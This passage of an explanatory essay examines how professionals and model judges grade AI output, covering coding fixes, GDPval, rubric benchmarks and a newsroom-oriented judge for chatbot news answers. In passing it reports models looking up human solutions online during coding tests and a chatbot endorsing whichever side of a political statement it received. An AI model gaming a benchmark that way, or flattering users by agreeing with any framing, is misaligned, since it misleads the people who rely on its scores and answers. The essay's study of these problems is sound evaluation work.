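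The models had only one attempt, while a human programmer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems.

Automatic tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, and these tests can reject a different but valid solution. METR had maintainers review fixes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and they found a wrongly rejected fix for only one of those problems. In this sample, the tests were far more likely to pass code that maintainers didn't want than to reject code they did want.

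### What maintainers object to

Some fixes passed the tests but did not solve the problem or broke something else. Others worked but had faults in how they were written, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's conventions. The share of acceptable fixes hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but this figure does not reflect an improvement in the failures, more of which were only about code quality.

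METR had found similar faults in a smaller study the year before. In *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 problems from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the attempts, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. All four lacked adequate new tests, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one still had a fault in its main function. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of the four, about a third of the time the original programmers typically spent on a whole task. A rejected attempt can therefore still save work, although these are rough estimates by people who don't maintain the projects.

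Maintainers are strict partly because other people will have to read and change the code for years. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells an AI programmer. One task, for example, is to write a new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the screen. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer's criteria reject this code, although an ordinary test would pass it.

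FrontierCode tries to turn such judgements into a test that developers can rerun. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 projects. They spent over 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours in total, which is about three years of full-time work for one person. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging the code, and less serious points about its quality. A fix that fails any blocker scores zero. KWBench applies the same rule to its mandatory criteria.

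Some criteria check restraint, such as whether the model changed only the files it needed to. For another, FrontierCode takes the tests the model wrote for its own fix and runs them on the original, broken program, where they should fail. If they pass, they don't detect the fault and wouldn't catch it if it came back.

Software, not the maintainers, grades the models' fixes. Programs check whatever they can, and a language model judges points such as readability. To test the criteria, each task's creator tried to get a pass with a deliberately bad solution, then wrote a good but unusual one to see whether the criteria would wrongly reject it. An editor could test a rubric for summaries the same way. If she can write a terrible summary that meets every criterion, the rubric needs more work.

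When Cognition launched FrontierCode in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks but only 13.4% on the hardest 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revised version that gives zero to a model that unfairly looks up a solution online. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable because the rules changed. Looking up solutions is a risk with public projects, and METR had to discard several attempts in its 2025 study because the model had found the human programmer's fix.

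Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode makes far fewer grading errors than an older benchmark, but they do not report how often a second maintainer of the same project would have chosen the same blockers. That would be useful to know, given how many human-written fixes that had already been accepted were rejected by METR's maintainers.

### Forty-four occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) extended professional grading well beyond software. The OpenAI researchers recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. One occupation covers news analysts and journalists, and another covers editors. Each task includes a request, any files needed to carry it out, and a professional's finished work.

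Other professionals in the same occupation graded a model by comparing its work with the human version, both unlabeled, and saying which was better or whether they were equally good. They graded a smaller set of 220 tasks, which would take a professional nearly seven hours each on average.

In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. A later conference poster for *GDPval* puts the best model at about 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Not all models released since then do better. Artificial Analysis (2026), which has adapted GDPval for its own tests, put GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. That gap means GPT-5.6 Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons.

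These results show that professional graders often like a model's work on a well-defined task at least as much as a colleague's.

But the graders were stating a preference, which can depend a lot on presentation. Claude Opus 4.1, which did particularly well on layout, came out ahead of GPT-5, which did particularly well on accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for visual faults and gave it some further help, its win rate rose by five percentage points. More than half of its PDFs had previously contained stray black squares. A client would be right to complain about those, but a newsroom that pastes text into its own page design has no reason to choose a model for how well it lays out documents.

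A preference also doesn't show whether either version is good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues had more experts rate GPT-5's losing work. Nearly half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable. Another 29% were bad or worse, including about 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In the remaining 23%, the experts disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's version. The win rate counts both a catastrophic error and a slightly weaker summary as losses, but a newsroom would care far more about the catastrophic error.

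### What a one-off task leaves out

GDPval gives the model everything it needs at the start and grades the result. It leaves out conversations with other people and work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge, confidential personal data or a company's own software. This excludes a large part of a reporter's job. A task could require a story based on interview notes, but it couldn't test whether the model would have found the right person to interview or noticed an evasive answer.

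The researchers shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A journalist's request to "just make sure it's fair" gives a developer even less context.

The 220 graded tasks also include only five for each occupation, so a result for journalists would depend on five assignments. The full set is large enough to compare models across many kinds of office work, but five tasks are too few to help an editor choose a tool.

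### What the grading costs

On average, a GDPval expert took 109 minutes to review a model's work, which cost $86 in wages. Doing the task from scratch took 404 minutes and cost $361. For each model, the researchers collected three attempts at every task and had three experts grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons. At a little over an hour per comparison, grading one model takes about a year of one person's work. OpenAI built an automated grader to reduce this expense.

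The time spent on review also limits how much a professional can gain from using the model. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as an expert. But its version beat the human one outright in only 39% of comparisons. If an expert reviews the model's work and redoes the task whenever it falls short of the human version, the average job takes:

4.5 minutes + 109 minutes + 0.61 × 404 minutes = 360 minutes

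That is only 11% less than the 404 minutes without AI. The calculation somewhat understates the time saved, because an expert would often repair the model's work instead of starting again. But even if the work were always good enough, an expert who spent 109 minutes reviewing it would finish at most 3.7 times as fast.

Newsroom tasks are usually smaller. If two editors each spend five minutes on each of 20 summaries, grading takes a combined three hours and 20 minutes. Writing good criteria will probably take longer, judging by the 40 hours per task at FrontierCode, but a newsroom can reuse the criteria to evaluate other models.

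### How far the experts agreed

| Field | What professional grading changed | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | Managers lost confidence in high published scores | Often low; the hospital did not measure it |
| Translation | A clear gap appeared between human and machine work | 0.58 and 0.41, where 1 is perfect |
| Software | About half of the fixes that passed tests became rejections | Maintainers accepted 68% of fixes that projects had already merged |
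| 44 occupations | Graders often preferred the model's work or called it a tie | 71% |

These figures measure different things, so they can't show that one profession is more consistent than another. Two people who each picked a winner by tossing a coin would agree half of the time, so the 71% for GDPval is 21 points above chance. The 68% for software probably makes the maintainers look more inconsistent than they are, because they could not run the projects' usual automatic checks and some of the standards may have changed since the fixes went in. On average, they judged the human fixes to be 90% of the way to acceptable, so most of the disagreement was probably about small changes.

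Graders often disagree, which makes small differences between tools hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons and GPT-5.4 in 83.0%. That lead of about two percentage points is a weak reason for a newsroom to pay much more. The 24-point gap that METR found is too large for disagreement to explain, particularly since METR had already allowed for the maintainers' inconsistency.

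### What journalism can take from these cases

Professional grading mattered most where the cheaper measure ignored something professionals routinely check. These measures ignored the patient's history in radiology, the meaning of the original text in translation, and the problems a fix might cause later in software maintenance. An editor can use this to decide what to check herself. A program can count the words in a summary as well as she can, but it may not detect that the summary presents an opposition councillor's accusation as fact.

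Graders also need the material they would have at work. Editors who grade summaries without the original articles will be in the same position as the radiologists without the earlier images. They can judge whether a summary reads well, but they will find it almost impossible to spot an omission or a reversed meaning.

How much professional grading a newsroom needs depends on the decision it has to make. If it only wants to pick the better of two models for a reporter's background reading, a rough measure that ranks them correctly is enough, and editors can check the ranking on a sample, as translators do in the WMT contests. If it wants to publish the output, it has to know how often the output is fit to publish, and METR's results suggest that an automatic score can greatly overstate this.

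Journalism lacks some of the features that make the software studies convincing. An open-source project has public rules and a few maintainers with the authority to apply them, and its automatic tests catch many faults before anybody reads the code. A summary can't be checked by running it. Editors at different outlets also follow different rules, as different hospitals do when they estimate bone age.

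METR's use of human work as a baseline is the easiest thing to copy. A newsroom could mix 20 AI summaries with 20 by its own reporters, remove the labels, and ask two editors which ones they would publish. Suppose they accept 12 of the AI summaries and 15 of the reporters'. The tool's 60% acceptance rate would look poor on its own, but it is 80% of the reporters' rate, and a difference of three summaries in a sample this small could easily be luck. The editors should also re-examine the five reporters' summaries they rejected, because either the reporters made mistakes or the editors are applying a standard the newsroom does not normally use.

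## Can a model apply professionals' criteria in their place?

Two editors can grade 40 summaries in an afternoon, but the newsroom will need new grades every time it changes the tool's prompt or model. Developers would rather use a model judge, which can grade thousands of summaries overnight. This helps only if the judge's grades resemble the editors'. Developers often report how closely they match as a percentage of agreement, which can be high even when the judge misses most of the bad summaries.

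### What the judge receives and returns

Most judges are ordinary language models with written instructions. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave each judge a user's question, a financial report and a list of criteria, and asked for a yes or no on every criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two other common formats: a single overall verdict and a separate score for each aspect of quality. Yes-or-no answers are the easiest for an editor to check. She can see whether a summary names the councillor who made an accusation, but she would find it harder to check a score of seven out of ten.

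A judge can also compare two outputs and pick the better one. Developers then have to vary the order in which the outputs appear, because models sometimes favour an answer based on its position.

To check a model judge, experts grade a batch of outputs without seeing the judge's grades. The developers use some of these outputs to improve the judge's instructions and hold back the rest for a final test, to guard against overfitting.

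### When 84% agreement means very little

Suppose an editor and a judge grade the same 100 summaries. Each passes 90, and they both pass 82.

| | Editor passes | Editor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | **90** | **10** | **100** |

They agree on 84 summaries, which sounds decent. But two people who each passed 90% of summaries at random would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

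kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

The judge catches only two of the ten summaries the editor would reject. A program that passed every summary would agree with her 90% of the time, but it would catch none of the ten, and its kappa would be 0.

An F1 score can mislead in the same way. Here the judge's F1 score is 0.91 for identifying good summaries but 0.20 for identifying bad ones, which are the ones an editor will mostly care about.

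Kappa is unreliable when failures are rare. If the judge had caught three of the ten bad summaries and still passed 90 in total, kappa would have doubled to 0.22. Developers can get a steadier kappa by adding more bad outputs to the test, but they have to remember that the test then contains a much higher share of failures than the newsroom's normal output.

Agreement between two editors is also a useful baseline. A kappa of 0.5 between the model judge and an editor is poor if two editors reach 0.9, but about as good as anyone could expect if they also reach 0.5.

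### Where dietitians and psychologists differed from the judge

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about model judges in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 requests for advice on diet and 25 on mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and a GPT-4 judge then chose the better answers. A judge that guessed would agree with the professionals about half the time.

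| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay users | 80% | 80% |

Telling the judge to act as an expert raised agreement by four percentage points. But it lowered the judge's agreement with psychologists about which answer was clearer from 70% to 40%.

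The experts' explanations show what the judge missed. One psychologist called an answer "harmful, bad" because it told someone with a couple of vague symptoms what they probably had. The judge often overlooked this kind of danger, and its explanations mostly repeated details from the request or the answers. It also tended to treat longer answers as clearer. A psychologist preferred a short answer about obsessive-compulsive disorder because a reader with the condition might find more detail worrying.

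The GPT-4 judge agreed more with lay users than with experts, perhaps because companies train models largely on ordinary people's preferences. A newsroom using such a judge might choose summaries that readers like but its editors would reject. GPT-4 is an old model, so the percentages are a poor guide to current judges.

### Who writes the criteria?

The 2024 judge had to decide for itself what made an answer good. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested how much written criteria help, and whether it matters who writes them. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already recorded a preference. Human annotators wrote criteria for each request, usually four to six, without seeing the answers. Seven models then tried to pick the preferred answer with no criteria, with criteria they had written themselves, and with the human ones. Four of them scored as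 follows:

| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven models were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human criteria than with their own. Having the models generate more criteria did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75% of the time with only two human criteria per request, compared with 58% with a full set of its own.

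One request asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human criteria required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic, so they favoured an answer that assumed 3%. A reporter could meet the same problem if she asked how much a council's budget had risen but supplied only this year's figures.

The researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. That explains how some judges did worse than chance, and it probably makes the benefit of human criteria look larger than it would be on ordinary work. But polish can also mislead readers of news. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the evaluation company Forum AI found that the most professional-looking chatbot answers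 were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors.

Even with human criteria, the best judge was right only about 85% of the time. Some of the remaining cases were probably matters of taste, but in others the judge applied a criterion correctly and then disregarded the result when choosing an answer. For example, one request required complete replacement code. The judge noted that an answer lacked it but chose that answer anyway because of its explanation. Developers can prevent this by having the judge return a verdict on each criterion and using ordinary code to reject any output that fails a mandatory one.

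Models may get better at writing criteria. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a newer method and a sensible test of it, which scores the same answers against machine-written and expert-written criteria and compares the rankings. A newsroom could run this test on 50 old summaries before trusting a model's criteria.

### Three models and three analysts

More recent model judges have applied criteria well in finance. Luan and colleagues compared three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) with three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience. Both panels answered 4,052 yes-or-no questions about whether a report met a criterion.

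The abstract reports 98.67% agreement between the models and the analysts, but that figure covers only the easy questions, the 2,867 (71%) on which the three models were unanimous and so were the three analysts. Over all 4,052 questions, the models' majority verdict matched the analysts' 90.42% of the time, with a kappa of 0.81.

A single model agreed with a single analyst 84.8% of the time on average, which is a strong result given that two analysts agreed with each other 81.1% of the time. The analysts split on about 23% of the questions, so no model could have matched every analyst on every question. For yes-or-no questions of this kind, replacing one analyst with a model would have barely changed how often the graders agreed.

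The researchers then used the models to choose the criteria. They started with 14,450 criteria that models had written after reading ten reports on each question, and kept the 3,687 on which the three judges agreed for all ten reports. They then dropped 1,087 that gave every report the same result, leaving 2,600.

Agreement shows that a criterion is repeatable, but not that it is important. "Does the report give the share price?" will easily pass a filter based on agreement, while "Does the report identify the main risk?" may not, though an investor would care more about the risk. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that their "gold" criteria are reproducible and informative but that they have no independent proof that each is correct. Analysts didn't choose the criteria, and the comparison with analysts tested only whether the models could apply them.

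### Showing the judge an expert's marking

Developers can also give a judge an example of expert grading. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this for professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and education. For each task, experts marked whether GPT-5's answer met each criterion and explained why, and senior experts checked the grades. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the task, the criteria and this graded answer, then graded another model's answer to the same task.

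The judge's rate of agreement with experts was 52 percentage points higher than its rate of disagreement. The researchers report that this was significantly better than the result for a judge without an example. If every case counted as one or the other, the judge agreed with experts 76% of the time, so roughly one verdict in four would still be wrong.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.2% when it attempted the tasks itself, the lowest of 14 models. But when given an expert's criteria and an example, it could grade models that did the tasks far better. Similarly, a trainee with a good checklist can spot a missing clause in a contract that she couldn't have drafted.

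Producing the examples takes a lot of expert labour, so the researchers used the judge on only 245 of the collection's 1,346 tasks. With about 17 criteria per task, those 245 required roughly 4,200 verdicts with written reasons. A newsroom that grades hundreds of similar council summaries could reuse a few examples and need much less expert labour.

### A judge for the news

Forum AI made the most detailed attempt in journalism, using model judges for the NewsBench comparison of chatbots. Its staff explained their method and tested some of the judges in the paper *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, October 2026).

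Forum AI began by interviewing senior people from journalism, intelligence, foreign policy, law, economics and universities. It showed them AI answers and asked what they noticed, what they compared, and what would have changed their minds. A small internal group turned the interviews into written standards. Other experts then labelled answers by these standards, and engineers adjusted the AI judges to reproduce the labels. The company's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* adds that the hardest cases go back to people.

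To assess sources, the judge sorts each citation into one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and flags state-controlled outlets. It flags Russia's RT but not the BBC, which is publicly funded but editorially independent. To assess neutrality, the judge first identifies the type of question. If the user requests an argument for one side, a chatbot that supplies it counts as neutral and one that refuses does not. If the question contains a false premise, the chatbot should correct it without overcorrecting.

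For political balance, Forum AI recruited a bipartisan advisory board and tested some questions in opposing versions. For example, it gave chatbots the statements "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". It reports that ChatGPT endorsed whichever one it received, and so failed both times. But the company's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that the number of experts from each party matters less than whether they can reason fairly about views they don't hold. That is reasonable, though outsiders can check party membership more easily than fairness. The paper does not give the politics of the two people who labelled the neutrality test.

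### How well the news judges did

Goldfarb and colleagues had two experts label the same material separately, and a senior expert settled disagreements. They measured the two experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, and aimed for at least 0.67. The last column below shows the share of the judge's labels that matched the final expert labels.

| What the judge decides | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge's labels that matched |
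|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 79% |
| Whether a state controls the outlet | 0.69 | 97% |
| Whether an answer is neutral | 0.72 | 86% |
| Which way an answer leans politically | 0.65 | 78% |

These are good results for difficult questions, particularly the 97%, which doesn't come from leaving most outlets unflagged. The result for political lean fell just short of the company's own threshold for experts. Forum AI had nevertheless reported that ChatGPT's neutrality failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to shrink this ratio, so they can't easily explain it, but a bias that the experts shared could.

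The neutrality test included many one-sided answers so that the researchers could measure how well the judge caught them. Such answers are rarer in everyday use, so false alarms make up a larger share of the answers the judge flags. Suppose 15 of every 100 chatbot answers are really one-sided, and the judge is right about 85% of the time on both one-sided and neutral answers, roughly its average in the test. It would correctly flag about 13 of the 15 one-sided answers and wrongly flag about 13 of the 85 neutral ones. In total, it would flag about 26% of answers as not neutral, and half of those verdicts would be wrong.

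Almost a quarter of the answers in NewsBench failed on neutrality. The true share could be much lower, although everyday answers may be easier to judge than the ones in the test. Forum AI could settle this by having experts grade a random sample of the benchmark's answers.

Factual accuracy has a more basic gap, because the error rates that NewsBench gives for each chatbot still need a published check against experts. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that nearly 36% of the chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. Five months later, Goldfarb and colleagues said the accuracy judge was at an earlier stage of validation and left its results for a later paper.

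### Did the experts make the difference?

The researchers also compared their source judge with two built without expert guidance. They gave the coding agents Claude Code and Codex a short description of the task and some unlabeled examples, and let each build a judge and revise it once. The expert-guided judge had a kappa of 0.79 at spotting bad sources, compared with 0.30 for the Codex version and 0.03 for the Claude Code version.

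The company concludes that a capable model alone cannot close the gap. The comparison doesn't quite prove this, because the company's own standards partly defined what counted as "bad", including commercial content, and the unguided agents had never seen those standards. A fairer test would give another model the finished standards and measure how much the further adjustments add.

The expert-guided judge was also much better at labelling individual sources than at scoring whole answers. Its overall sourcing scores correlated only 0.37 with the experts' scores, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. An editor could use it to find a citation to RT, but should be wary of using it to decide which of two answers has the better sources.

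### Who pays for the judge?

Forum AI argues that AI companies should not grade their own work. Its founders are Campbell Brown, a former CNN anchor who ran Meta's news partnerships, and Robbie Goldfarb, who worked on AI safety at Meta. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that the company raised $3 million, partly from the venture fund of the AI company Perplexity, and charges a monthly fee for evaluations. Its experts, some of whom are paid and others of whom own shares, include Larry Summers, a Democratic former Treasury secretary, and Kevin McCarthy, a Republican former House speaker.

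HumanX's conference profile *Campbell Brown* lists AI labs among the organisations the company helps. The company is separate from the labs but may depend on them for income, much as an auditor depends on the firms it audits. It also sells expert guidance, so it has a commercial reason to find that such guidance is essential. Both facts are good reasons for someone else to repeat the tests, though neither makes the results wrong. Repeating them will be hard while the company keeps its questions secret to prevent developers from training for them.

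### Affordable standards, or partial ones?

The main reason to use a model as a judge is scale. Luan and colleagues needed three verdicts on each of about 144,500 combinations of a report and a criterion. At a minute per verdict, people would have needed over 7,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. No newsroom would pay for that, so the realistic alternative to a model is often no check, or an editor's impression of a few examples. A model can also keep applying the same list after a thousand summaries, whereas the teaching consultants got bored.

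The argument against using a model as a judge is that it can apply only criteria that someone has written down or shown it. Editors keep discovering new criteria as they read, but Goldfarb and colleagues fix their criteria before they adjust the judge. This makes results comparable, but the judge may miss a new kind of fault until a person notices it.

Written standards can also hide disagreement. When two experts labelled an answer differently, a senior expert chose one label and the judge learned to reproduce it. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel might have produced different labels, and they plan to record ambiguous cases. Such a record would be useful in a newsroom, where ambiguous cases are often the ones an editor most needs to see.

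Experts can also make mistakes in their criteria, which a model judge will then repeat thousands of times. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. However, that assessment came from an "expert panel" that was GPT-5.5 playing five specialists, so the rubric writers may have been right in some cases.

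The objections are strongest when a model judge decides what to publish, and weaker when it helps developers compare versions of a tool. A developer can still use a judge that checks attribution well but tone badly to find out whether an update has made the tool's attribution worse. Editors' grades are partial too, as their disagreements show, and the judge's standards are at least written down, so editors can object to them.

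### Keeping the judge honest

The most useful safeguard is for experts to keep grading a random sample, as editors do with Stet at *The New York Times*. The sample has to include outputs that the judge passed, because an editor who reviews only the failures won't see the errors the judge missed. It also has to be fairly large. If 5% of the passed summaries are bad, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them, while a sample of 60 has a 5% chance. Grading 60 summaries at five minutes each takes five hours. Stet has no published results, so the argument for such samples is based mostly on this arithmetic.

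The evidence is better for using several models as judges and sending their disagreements to a person. In the finance study, the models split on 15% of the questions, and the analysts also split on 60% of those. When the models were unanimous, the analysts split on only 17%. An editor with limited time could therefore start with the cases where the judges disagree. But the models were unanimous on 38 questions where all three analysts gave the opposite answer, so the random sample is still necessary.

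Using judges from different companies also lets researchers check for favouritism, since a model might score its own maker's products too highly. Luan and colleagues removed each model from the panel in turn, and the ranking of ten research tools hardly changed.

Whenever the model behind the judge changes, the newsroom should have the judge regrade a fixed set of outputs that experts have already graded. For example, the pass rate for summaries might rise from 80% to 88% in the month that a supplier updates the judge. If the new judge also passes 88% of the previous month's summaries, it has become more lenient and the tool has probably not improved.

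A judge's verdicts normally vary somewhat even without an update. When the finance researchers ran the same judge three times on the same material, 9% of its verdicts changed at least once. A newsroom should measure this variation before it treats a small difference as meaningful. Goldfarb and colleagues retest their judges on expert-labelled answers after each adjustment and aim to keep 65% of their questions the same from one round to the next. They don't report what happened to a finished judge when its underlying model changed.

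Aich and colleagues tested whether a model can also check the criteria themselves. They planted faults in sound rubrics, such as duplicated or missing criteria, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault. It was right 57% of the time overall but recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. An editor who followed its advice would spend much of her time fixing criteria that had no faults.
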